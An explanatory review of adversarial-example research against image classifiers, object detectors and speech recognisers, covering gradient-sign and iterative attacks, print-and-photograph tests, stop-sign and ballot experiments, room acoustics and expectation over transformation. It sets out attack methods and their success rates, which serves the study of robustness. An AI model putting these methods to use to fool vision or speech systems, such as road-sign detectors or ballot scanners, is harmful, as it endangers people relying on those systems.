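# Physical-world and audio adversarial examples, and how they shaped robustness research

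## Adversarial examples, threat models and the path through a sensor

An adversarial example is an input, such as a photograph, a road sign or a speech recording, that someone alters on purpose to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The alteration is often so slight that a person notices nothing odd. A physical-world adversarial example has to reach the model through a camera or microphone, so the attacker prints a picture, puts stickers on a sign or plays a sound through a loudspeaker. Most of the founding experiments date from 2016 to 2020 and used models that newer ones have since replaced. These experiments changed what researchers assume about an attacker when they test robustness, which is how well vision and speech systems keep giving correct outputs under attack.

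The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They treated an image as a list x of pixel values and looked for the smallest change δ, called the perturbation, that would make a network f assign a label l of their own choosing:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l, with every pixel of x + δ still in its legal range.

The smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification is hard to compute exactly, but an approximate method found a misclassified near-copy of every image tried. The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. With random noise about sixteen times larger, the digits were hardly readable, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

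In all of these attacks, the attacker calculated x + δ and passed those numbers directly to the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes such direct access as a common and often implicit assumption of the field. The assumption suits a malware scanner, which receives files from strangers, much better than it suits a car's camera.

### Computing a small change

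Attacks on images usually limit the perturbation δ by its max norm, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, which lets every pixel change by up to ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified this limit in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by the precision of the data. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any difference below 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier should ignore changes smaller than that.

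Their explanation of why classifiers do not ignore them starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Push every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the total moves by εmn. Take 100,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007: the total moves by 7, though no input has moved visibly. Goodfellow and his co-authors conjectured that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Let J(x, y) be the cost, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label y, and let ∇J be its gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel raises the cost. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step:

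x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Suppose three pixels have the values (120, 64, 200) on a scale from 0 to 255, the gradient at those pixels is (0.3, −0.02, 0.9), and ε is 2. The signs of the gradient are (+1, −1, +1), so the altered pixels are (122, 62, 202). The second pixel changes as much as the third, although its gradient is 45 times smaller, because the method changes every pixel by the full ε. An ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

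The gradient-sign method has held up better than the linear explanation of adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that explanation and found more non-linearity along the gradient-sign direction than along a random one, which contradicts the explanation's basic assumption. Theorists are still studying the cause, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that small perturbations can fool most networks of a type long standard in vision.

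A single large step is imprecise because the gradient changes along the way. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) therefore used many small steps. Their basic iterative method moves each pixel by α (one level out of 255 in their experiments), recomputes the gradient, and clips any pixel that is more than ε from its original value. In the example above, the first step gives (121, 63, 201). If the second pixel's gradient is now positive, the next step gives (122, 64, 202). A third step with all signs positive would give (123, 65, 203), but the first and last pixels would then exceed the limit, so clipping leaves (122, 65, 202). The second pixel ends up above its starting value, whereas the fast method put it below.

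Both methods merely push the model away from the right answer, and among the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, that often yields a dull mistake such as one breed of sled dog for another. The least-likely-class version picks the label the model considers least probable, y_LL, and lowers the cost of that label instead:

x′ ← clip(x′ − α·sign(∇J(x′, y_LL)))

If the gradient for that label has the signs (+, −, −), the first step changes (120, 64, 200) to (119, 65, 201). Kurakin and his co-authors compared the methods on 50,000 ImageNet images supplied as files. The fast method roughly halved the share of correct top predictions even at the smallest ε, but larger values helped little until the noise began to make the images hard for people to recognize too. The least-likely-class method destroyed most correct classifications at a fairly small ε, but its perturbations were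 much finer, so one would expect a camera to lose them.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. The goal may be any error or, in a targeted attack, one particular output. This difference matters more in speech than in vision. Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Audio Adversarial Examples* that an attacker gains little from making a recogniser misspell "sentence", and that a useful attack makes it transcribe a command the attacker chose.

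An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they have the model's parameters and can compute ∇J directly, to black-box, where they can at most send queries and see the outputs. Some black-box systems return probabilities and others only a label, and some cap the number of queries. Carlini and Athalye's group advise anyone testing a defence to assume the attacker has full knowledge, as cryptographers do, because a system that withstands an informed attacker also withstands an uninformed one, but the reverse isn't true.

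The permitted changes are the hardest part of a threat model to define for physical attacks. A max-norm limit is easy to state and check, but an attacker using a sticker has no reason to stay within it, and researchers later disagreed about whether it describes any real attacker. Whatever limits a study uses, it should report them alongside its results. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act in the physical world, warns that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model, and that rates for different goals are not comparable.

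An attacker without access to a model's parameters may still succeed through transfer, where an example built to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on small digit-recognition networks. They perturbed digits to fool one network, and a second network of a different size misclassified 20.3% of them. The second network made no errors on digits with stronger random noise.

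*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) described how to attack a model by training a substitute for it. The attacker collects a handful of inputs, gets the target's labels for them, and trains the substitute on those labels. The attacker then shifts the inputs in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, gets the target's labels for the new inputs, and trains again. After a few rounds, the substitute's decision boundaries roughly match the target's, and the attacker can run an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute. An image model hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting examples, while models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. These attacks were untargeted, and the altered files were sent directly to the service. The substitute can be a different kind of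 model from the target. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic regression could both serve as substitutes for every technique tested except decision trees.

In audio, by contrast, a review of attacks on voice systems (*SoK*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020) found that examples built by following the gradient almost never transferred, even between two copies of a recogniser trained with the same data, architecture and initial random seeds. For physical attacks on vision, *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) still ranks transfer between models as the most critical hurdle to practical use.

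### Classifiers and detectors

An image classifier returns one label for a whole picture, while an object detector returns a labelled box for each object of interest it finds, which may be many or none. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) insisted on this distinction in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* because a road-sign classifier is almost useless unless something finds the sign first.

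A detector has to locate an object as well as label it, which makes the attacker's job harder. Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors that recur in the early experiments, first proposes many regions that might hold an object, then labels each region and adjusts its box. Several overlapping regions of different sizes may cover one stop sign. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) note in *ShapeShifter* that an attacker has to cause a wrong label in all of them, because one correct label is enough for the detector to report the sign. The other detector, YOLO, divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and labels from each cell, using pixels that may lie outside the predicted box.

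The boxes are also imprecise. The usual score is the area that the predicted and true boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, and 0.5 or higher often counts as correct. A box of 10 by 10 pixels that shifts sideways by 3 pixels shares 70 pixels with the original out of 130 covered, a score of 0.54. It would count as correct even though the pattern inside the box has moved by almost a third of the box's width. Lu and colleagues suspected that such shifts would disrupt adversarial patterns, and that a test on neatly cropped signs would miss the effect.

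### How a speech recogniser works

A digital recording is a list of numbers, typically 16,000 per second. The recogniser cuts it into frames of about 20 milliseconds, or 320 numbers each, often overlapping. For each frame, it computes the sound's energy at each frequency and groups the frequencies roughly as human hearing does. It then takes logarithms, because perceived loudness is not proportional to intensity, and keeps a compact summary of the result. Engineers designed these steps by hand rather than having the model learn them.

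A neural network then turns the features into probabilities for each frame. In DeepSpeech, the system that Carlini and Wagner attacked, these are probabilities over letters, the space and a special blank. A decoder turns the probabilities for fifty frames a second into text. It merges repeated letters and then drops the blanks, so the frame labels l, l, o, blank, c, k, k become "lock". Many frame sequences collapse to the same phrase. A greedy decoder takes the most probable label in every frame and collapses the result, while a beam-search decoder keeps several candidates and chooses the most probable phrase. Kaldi, another frequent target, follows an older hybrid design in which a network estimates which speech sound is present at each moment and a separate search uses a language model to find the most probable word sequence.

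Neither design represents all speech recognisers today. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), a running comparison that listed 86 recognisers in March 2026, includes DeepSpeech-style decoders alongside several newer types. Some of these are large language models that generate each piece of text based on what came before. An attack that exploits one decoder's rules may fail against another type.

Researchers score transcripts by word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference text. If the reference is "turn off the kitchen light" and the output is "turn of the light now", one substitution, one deletion and one insertion in a five-word reference give a WER of 60%. Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) describes WER as the long-standing standard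 metric but criticises its strict matching, which penalises trivial differences in form. In attack studies, the reference can be the words actually spoken, in which case a high WER means that the attack did damage, or the attacker's chosen phrase, in which case a low WER means that it succeeded.

### From the object to the model's input

A physical alteration passes through a channel before it reaches the model as numbers. For an image, the channel begins with the printer, which can reproduce only some colours, and those with some error. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists the further difficulties for a road sign: distance and viewing angle that change as the car moves, light and weather, dirt on the lens or the sign, and a camera that may not register a very faint change. The attacker also cannot control the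 background, which a digital attack can alter. Software then crops and resizes the photograph, so the model's pixels no longer line up with those in the attacker's file. The list has hardly changed since. *AdvScene* (2026) describes viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing and sensor noise as a central challenge.

Loss of detail is the easiest of these to quantify. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, consider a decal two metres wide on a vehicle's roof, with 256 design dots along each side, seen from an aircraft at 5.6 centimetres per camera pixel. About seven dots fall within each camera pixel in each direction, and the sensor averages them. If the attacker brightens one dot by 8 levels and darkens its neighbour by 8, the two changes cancel out in the average. The effect of colour limits is less predictable.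 In the same study's simulations, restricting the design to colours measured from a real printer made the attack weaker on some models and stronger on others.

Sound passes through a loudspeaker, a room with its own background noise, and a microphone. The room has a convenient description, the room impulse response: what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker emitted one very short click. The direct sound arrives first, followed by echoes from walls and furniture. If the room behaves as a linear system that does not change over time, as *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems* (2020) assumes along with most of this literature, the recording of any sound x is its convolution with the response h:

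recorded(n) = Σₖ h(k)·x(n − k)

Suppose a room's only echo arrives one sample later at half strength, so h = (1, 0.5). If a speaker plays the signal (1, −1), the microphone records (1, −0.5, −0.5). The second sample is −1 plus half of the earlier 1, and the third is only the echo of the −1. If the speaker plays (1, 1) instead, the microphone records (1, 1.5, 0.5). The room weakens the second sample of the rapidly alternating signal and strengthens that of the steady one, so it changes the shape of a perturbation as well as its loudness.

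Real responses are much longer. In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) describe a simulated room measuring 8 by 7 by 2.8 metres, in which sound takes 0.4 seconds to fall by 60 decibels. At 16,000 samples a second, the echoes of each sample spread over some 6,400 later ones. The response also depends on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, the walls, and the people present, so it is practically impossible to predict exactly, but an attacker can simulate it. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) generates responses from a room's dimensions, the two positions and the reverberation time, while *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) uses responses recorded in various real places. Background noise and any distortion in the equipment also affect the sound, but convolution does not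 account for them.

In early 2016 nobody had tested whether tiny, precisely tuned changes survive the path through a camera or microphone. Earlier physical attacks used garbled sounds that phones accepted as commands, or a photograph held up to a face-recognition camera, but none relied on a barely visible perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that zero-mean random noise has no expected effect along any fixed direction, so a noisy sensor need not cancel a well-aimed perturbation. But blur, resampling and echoes act on the perturbation itself and can average it away. The original argument for a small ε was also that a sensor would discard changes of that size. Kurakin and his co-authors then printed their images and photographed them with a phone to test whether the photographs would still fool the classifier.

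## Printed images photographed with a phone

Kurakin and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures to fool Inception v3, a pretrained image classifier whose parameters they knew, and set out pairs of clean and altered pictures on pages with a QR code in each corner. They printed the pages at 600 dots per inch on a Ricoh office printer and photographed them by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light, with the camera pointed roughly straight at the paper. Software then found the four QR codes, warped the photograph to move the codes to their known positions, and cropped out each picture at its original size. The team discarded any photograph in which the software missed a code, usually losing 3% to 6% of the images.

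Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio deliberately controlled lighting, distance and angle only loosely, so that small variations could destroy any perturbation that depended on exact pixel values. They also did nothing to help the attacks survive printing and photographing, so they regarded their success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who planned for the camera could achieve. They tested the fast, basic iterative and least-likely-class methods, each with an ε of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255, using 102 randomly chosen images for each combination of method and ε. People see changes of up to 16 levels as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

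### Counting the attacks that a photograph undoes

Kurakin's team defined the destruction rate as the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after a transformation such as printing and photographing the image.

d = (clean file right, altered file wrong, altered photo right) ÷ (clean file right, altered file wrong)

Suppose a model correctly labels 80 of 100 clean images, and the attack makes it mislabel 50 of those 80. The destruction rate counts only these 50, because the model got 20 images wrong without any attack and the attack failed on another 30. If the model correctly labels 20 of the 50 after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 20/50, or 40%, and the other 30 attacks have survived.

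The destruction rate doesn't measure how often an attack works before the images are printed and photographed. If an attack fools the model on 10 files and the model classifies one of them correctly once it is photographed, the rate is 10%. An attack that fools the model on 80 files and loses 40 has a rate of 50%, but it leaves 40 misclassified photographs instead of 9. The rate also doesn't distinguish between causes of error. A photograph that the model misreads because of blur counts as a surviving attack, and so does a least-likely-class picture that has lost the label the attacker chose but received another wrong one.

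These are the results for ε = 16, counting only the model's top prediction:

| Method | Altered files read correctly | Clean photos read correctly | Altered photos read correctly | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely-class | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The least-likely-class method was nearly perfect on digital images, but printing and photographing them undid 72.2% of its attacks. The same process undid only 12.5% of the attacks from the fast method, which was the weakest on digital images. Photographs of unaltered images are the fairest baseline because they went through the same printer and phone. Compared with that baseline, the fast method lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points and the least-likely-class method by 11.

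The samples are small. The reported accuracies imply that the fast method's 12.5% amounts to six, seven or eight images. But the two methods ranked in the same order at every ε, usually with a wide gap. At ε = 4, photographing the images undid 46.7% of fast attacks and 90.3% of least-likely-class attacks, and the model classified the least-likely-class photographs almost as accurately as the clean ones (75.8% against 76.8%). Kurakin and his co-authors concluded that an attacker using the fast method at ε = 16 could expect the model to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs. That total is correct, but the model also misclassified a fifth of the clean photographs, so not all of the errors can be attributed to the attack.

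### Why the stronger attack survived less

Kurakin's team attributed the difference to how subtle the perturbations are. The fast method leaves a coarse, strong pattern, while the iterative methods do not always use the whole perturbation budget and produce finer patterns whose pixels depend on one another. Printing disturbs almost all of those pixels. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), an average of 99.34% of pixels differed between digital patterns and camera images of their printed versions.

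Even without a camera, multi-step attacks also transfer somewhat less well between models than single-step ones, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) attributes this to overfitting. With the total step size held equal, a multi-step attack fits more closely to the network that produced its gradients. A phone camera followed by Inception v3 is in effect a slightly different model from Inception v3 alone, so overfitting is a plausible cause of the photographic result too, though neither study tested this with photographs.

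A real attacker would test altered images on a computer and print only those that worked best. Kurakin's team imitated this by repeating every condition with 102 preselected images. To qualify, an image had to be labeled correctly in its clean version and wrongly in its altered version, with the right label outside the model's top five guesses and at least 80% confidence in its top prediction. Selection helped the fast method, whose destruction rate at ε = 16 fell from 12.5% to 5.1%. It hurt the iterative methods at every ε. At ε = 16, the basic method's rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%, and the least-likely-class method's rose from 72.2% to 87.5%.

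The team's explanation is that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels. Selecting the most confident errors would then also select the most fragile perturbations. The destruction rate excludes pictures the model misreads without an attack, both with and without this selection, so their removal can't explain the result. Even the fast method benefited from selection only when judged by the model's top prediction. When an attack counts as undone once the right label returns to the top five, selection raised the fast method's destruction rate at ε = 8 from 40.0% to 70.8%.

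### Separate distortions and a phone app

Printing and photographing combine many distortions, so the team also applied five of them separately, on a computer, to 1,000 images with ε = 16. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of attacks by the fast and basic iterative methods and fewer than 20% of least-likely-class attacks, presumably because such changes shift or scale all pixels together and leave the adversarial pattern intact. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80% or 90% of attacks by the iterative methods. None of the five distortions undid every attack, and attacks by the fast method again survived most often.

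Compression still gives little protection. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images against perturbations with an ε of 2 to 8. Light JPEG compression weakened the attacks slightly. Heavier compression harmed the detectors more than it helped them, and they generally still misjudged the altered images.

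Kurakin's team also tested several prints with the TensorFlow Camera Demo, a phone app that used a different classifier from the one they had attacked. It recognised a clean print of a washing machine as a "washer" but misclassified the altered prints. The team repeated the demonstration live at GeekPwn 2016, a hacking event. An altered image could therefore fool a different model even when printed and viewed through a camera, but the team didn't report how often this happened.

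### What the set-up left out

The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) says that this experiment and a study of printed eyeglass frames from the same year "ignited the discussion" of physical adversarial examples. The test conditions were easy, however. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) describes the setting as "approximately axis-aligned", meaning that the camera faced the page almost squarely. The software then used the QR codes to remove most of the remaining slant and give the model a neatly cropped square. Lu and colleagues' objection to cropped road signs applies here too, because cropping and resizing remove most of the effect of distance and angle. Later print-and-photograph work was more demanding. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) describes a method called D2P,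 whose developers photographed their prints every 15 degrees from −60 to 60.

The attacker in Kurakin's experiment could also alter the background, unlike someone tampering with a road sign. Photographing the prints lowered accuracy even on randomly chosen clean images in all twelve conditions, by between 1 and 11 percentage points. In one condition with preselected clean images, accuracy fell from 100% to 77.1%. Poor photographs therefore probably caused some of the errors that were counted as surviving attacks.

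### Newer printers and models

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, using a Canon colour laser printer, an iPhone 13 Pro and only six images. The model classified five of the six clean images correctly, both as files and as photographs. After a twelve-step iterative attack with ε = 8, it classified three of the photographs correctly but none of the files.

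They then included printing and photographing in the attack. At each step they printed the current version, photographed it and computed the loss from the photograph. To decide how to adjust the file, they calculated the gradient as if printing and photographing had left the image unchanged. This works because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. The approximation gets the size of that change wrong but its direction right, which is enough for an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. With ε = 4, the model now misclassified all six photographs, though it still classified three of the six files correctly. The iterative attack's weakness on printed images therefore came at least partly from optimising for the file rather than the photograph. Six images are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the method needs a new print and photograph for every step.

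A larger test used ballot papers. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, imagined a corrupt printing firm that produces ballots on which some empty bubbles look blank to voters but count as marked when a machine reads them. They trained six classifiers themselves, since no manufacturer's model was available, and passed 500 altered blank bubbles through an office laser printer and a scanner. With ε = 16, which they judged invisible on paper, all six models misread every altered bubble as a file. Once printed, the results split:

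- a support vector machine, which is a simple linear classifier, still misread every bubble;
- CaiT, a vision transformer, read 13.6% correctly;
- Twins, another vision transformer, read 84.4% correctly, and the convolutional network ResNet-20 read 96.2%;
- two other convolutional networks read all of them correctly.

Success on digital files was again a poor predictor of success on paper. ResNet-20 had failed completely on files at an ε of only 4. Printing weakened the attack partly because a monochrome laser printer makes grey by scattering black dots. These dots also cut accuracy on clean bubbles from over 99% to under 90% until the team added a step to remove the noise. The attack did not account for the printer or the noise removal. Mahmood and colleagues point out that even a 5% success rate could reverse a close race.

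### When distance and angle change

Evidence that small changes of view defeat these attacks predates Kurakin's prints. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG) using only digital files. They computed the smallest perturbation they could find that pushed the right label out of the top five, then gave the model only part of the picture, resized to fill its input. AlexNet's top-5 accuracy was 78.4% on clean pictures, 0.5% on altered ones, and 78.0% on altered ones cropped to the object. Across the three models and several kinds of crop, accuracy recovered to between 71% and 84%, or between 64% and 78% when the perturbations came from the gradient-sign method.

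Their explanation treats the classifier as linear near an image x of a recognised object, so adding a perturbation δ gives a score of roughly w·x + w·δ, where w is the model's weights. Cropping and resizing, written T, changes this to w·T(x) + w·T(δ). The model was trained on objects at many sizes and positions, so the first term barely changes. It had no such training on perturbations, so T(δ) no longer lines up with the weights and the second term shrinks.

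The recovery was nearly complete partly because the experiment used minimal perturbations. These only just push a picture over the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance may bring it back. When Luo's team fixed the size of the gradient-sign perturbation at 5.3 levels for every picture, cropping to the object raised AlexNet's accuracy from 8.6% to 52.3%, well short of the 81.9% it reached on clean crops. An attacker who knew the crop could compute a perturbation for it, which brought accuracy back down to 3% or less. Shifting the crop then restored most of the accuracy.

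In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed stop signs from a car window, cropped 100 of them, and altered each with three methods so that YOLO, an object detector, would find nothing. They allowed an ε of 51 for the fast method, about three times Kurakin's largest, to show that even a strong attack would fail. They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the printed signs were so small, these distances correspond to seeing a real sign from several metres away.

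| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% | n/a | n/a |
| Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Minimal perturbation | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

At half a metre, the iterative attack more than halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO found the altered signs about as often as the clean ones, but it found only 28 of the 100 clean signs, so the test could show little effect from any attack.

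Some perturbations worked better from farther away. The team also altered 30 signs to fool a separate sign classifier and showed the prints to YOLO. Signs altered with the fast method had a destruction rate of 70% at 0.5 metres but only 22% at 1.5 metres. Lu and his co-authors suggest that these perturbations were coarser and so easier for a camera to capture from a distance. The reported percentages are consistent with counting only the signs whose clean prints YOLO had detected, in which case the 22% would be two signs out of nine. They conclude, more cautiously, that a perturbation works best at a particular distance and less well when the camera is nearer or farther.

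Lu's team tested their attack on the road by fixing poster-sized prints to a real stop sign and driving towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames per second. In one run, YOLO reported a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, and the team attributed even those two errors to ordinary detector error. They tested the effect of angle only in a small laboratory experiment. From about 20 centimetres, YOLO consistently mistook an altered sign for a toilet at one angle and recognised it at the others. The team argued that a car sees a sign in many frames as it approaches, so a simple majority vote would outweigh a few errors. They also admitted that their attack wasted effort on outputs unrelated to stop signs, such as box coordinates, and that the effect of angle needed a proper experiment.

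In all these tests the attacker had computed the perturbation for one view, but the classifier received it resampled from another. About a week later, Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, showed how little resampling may be enough to defeat an attack. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by a factor of 1.002 returned the classifier to the right label. A crop from a hand-held photograph is unlikely to be that exact, so the fast attacks that still worked in Kurakin's phone photographs must have tolerated more misalignment than this finely optimised picture did. Lu's team had asked whether anyone could build an example that works from most viewpoints, and thought that adversarial examples might otherwise prove "a curiosity with little practical impact". Athalye responded by optimising one picture over many random scales and angles at once. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017),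 in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, had themselves made a physical stop sign that a detector missed, using changes that anyone could see.

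## Objects and patches optimised over simulated conditions

Athalye and colleagues built on the robust cat picture to develop a general method, expectation over transformation (EOT), and used it to make solid objects that a classifier misclassified from most viewpoints. EOT optimises a single perturbation to work on average over many simulated conditions, such as different distances, angles and lighting. The attacker needs a classifier whose parameters they know and a program that simulates the physical channel. They fabricate the object only at the end, so they don't have to photograph it during optimisation.

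### Averaging over many views

An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′, close to the original x, that maximises log P(y_t | x′), the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label y_t. With EOT, the attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations. Each transformation t turns what the attacker makes into what the classifier receives, so t(x′) might be the altered picture rotated by 10 degrees and slightly darkened. The attack then repeats four steps:

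1. Draw a batch of random transformations from T.
2. Apply each one to the current x′ and compute the target label's log-probability.
3. Work backwards through the classifier and the transformation to find how each pixel of x′ affects that result.
4. Average these gradients over the batch and adjust x′ accordingly.

Optimising a perturbation for its average score over several views can make it succeed in views where one tuned to a single view fails. Suppose an image has two pixels, the perturbation δ can change each by up to 1, and the attack succeeds in any view where its score is at least 0.4. In the first view the score is (1, −0.5)·δ, which is the change to the first pixel minus half the change to the second. In the second view it is (1, 0.8)·δ. Tuning δ for the first view alone gives δ = (1, −1), which scores 1.5 in that view but fails in the second with a score of 0.2. The average of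 the two scores is (1, 0.15)·δ, which is highest at δ = (1, 1). This perturbation scores 0.5 and 1.8, so it succeeds in both views, although its score in the first is two thirds lower than before.

When raw scores are averaged, high scores in easy views can make up for a low score in a difficult one. Averaging log-probabilities reduces this problem. Raising the target's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.69 to its logarithm, whereas raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds less than 0.1. Most of the remaining gain therefore comes from improving the views where the attack still fails.

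Athalye's team also wanted the altered object to keep looking like the original, so they subtracted a penalty for visible change:

maximise E[ log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂ ], averaged over t drawn from T

LAB is a colour space in which colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different to people. The penalty is the LAB distance between the altered and original versions after both have gone through the same transformation, because the classifier receives only the transformed version. A larger weight λ on this penalty makes the perturbation subtler but less often successful. Unlike the ε of earlier attacks, λ does not cap the change to any single pixel.

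### Rendering a texture as Mx + b

The transformations of a flat picture are easy to write down and differentiate. A solid object is harder because the attacker controls its texture, a flat colour pattern that covers the surface, while the classifier receives an image of one side of the object against a background. But once the pose, camera and lighting are fixed, each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of the texture's pixels plus a constant. The whole view is then Mx + b, where x is the texture, each row of M contains the weights for one pixel of the view, and b contains the background and any added light.

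For example, a texture could have three dots with brightness 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the view could have three pixels. The first pixel shows the first dot, the second falls halfway between the other two dots, and the third shows a grey background of 0.5. The rows of M are then (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0, 0), and b is (0, 0, 0.5), so the rendered view is (0.2, 0.75, 0.5). If the classifier's gradient at the second pixel is 4, the second and third dots each receive a gradient of 2, because each has a weight of 0.5 in that pixel. The third pixel contributes no gradient to the texture because it shows only the background.

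If the object turns, M changes. The third dot may disappear from view and receive no gradient, so optimising the whole surface requires averaging over many poses. Standard rendering software already works out which point of the texture appears at each pixel. Athalye and his co-authors modified a renderer to output this information, then differentiated Mx + b instead of the renderer itself. Computing M and b for new poses was slow, so each batch of 40 views could reuse up to 32 from the previous step.

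For objects they meant to print, the team also simulated errors from printing and photographing them. The simulation allowed any rotation, multiplied the brightness by 0.5 to 2, scaled each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3 to imitate a 3D printer's colour errors, and added camera noise. The camera distance varied much less, from 2.5 to 3.0 in the simulation's units.

### From 1,000 images to a turtle and a baseball

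All the tests used Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin's team had attacked, and target labels picked at random. One test used 1,000 altered ImageNet pictures, each shown to the classifier under 1,000 newly drawn combinations of scale, rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way, brightness, noise and position. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 96.4% of these views.

They next took ten 3D models, including a barrel, a dog, a sofa and a taxi, and optimised a texture for each of 20 target labels per model. The mean success rate was 83.4% over 100 new poses for each of these 200 cases. The standard deviation was 21.7 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for flat pictures. The team had tried four values of λ per case and aimed for over 90% success on a separate set of poses, so the lower mean implies that some cases fell well short of that target.

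Finally, they had two objects printed in full colour, a turtle optimised to be classified as a rifle and a baseball optimised to be classified as an espresso. They walked around each one, moved it up and down, and took 100 photographs.

| Test | Clean version recognised | Target label | Another wrong label | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 70.0% | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
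| 200 object and target pairs, simulated | 68.8% | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle, 100 photographs | 100% | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball, 100 photographs | 100% | 59% | 31% | 10% |

These photographs are easier to interpret than Kurakin's because Inception v3 recognised the clean prints of the turtle and baseball every time, so poor photography can hardly explain the errors on the altered ones. The other wrong labels were often close to the target. After "rifle", the turtle's most frequent labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the classifier often labelled the baseball "coffee" or "bakery". The classifier failed to recognise the altered turtle in 98 of 100 photographs, which would be enough for an attacker who only wanted to hide it.

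### Why wider conditions need larger changes

The average colour change per pixel was about 100 times larger for the simulated objects than for the flat images. The team also set λ differently in the two experiments, so the comparison isn't clean, but they reported that a perturbation generally has to be larger to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling than to survive only rotation of up to 30 degrees.

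The toy case shows why. To reach 0.4 in the first view alone, the attacker needs to change each pixel by only about 0.27, using δ = (0.27, −0.27). To reach it in both views, the smallest workable limit on the change to each pixel is 0.4, with δ = (0.4, 0). Changing the second pixel helps in one view and hurts in the other, so the attacker has to change the first pixel more. As the range of views grows, fewer changes help in all of them, so those changes have to be larger.

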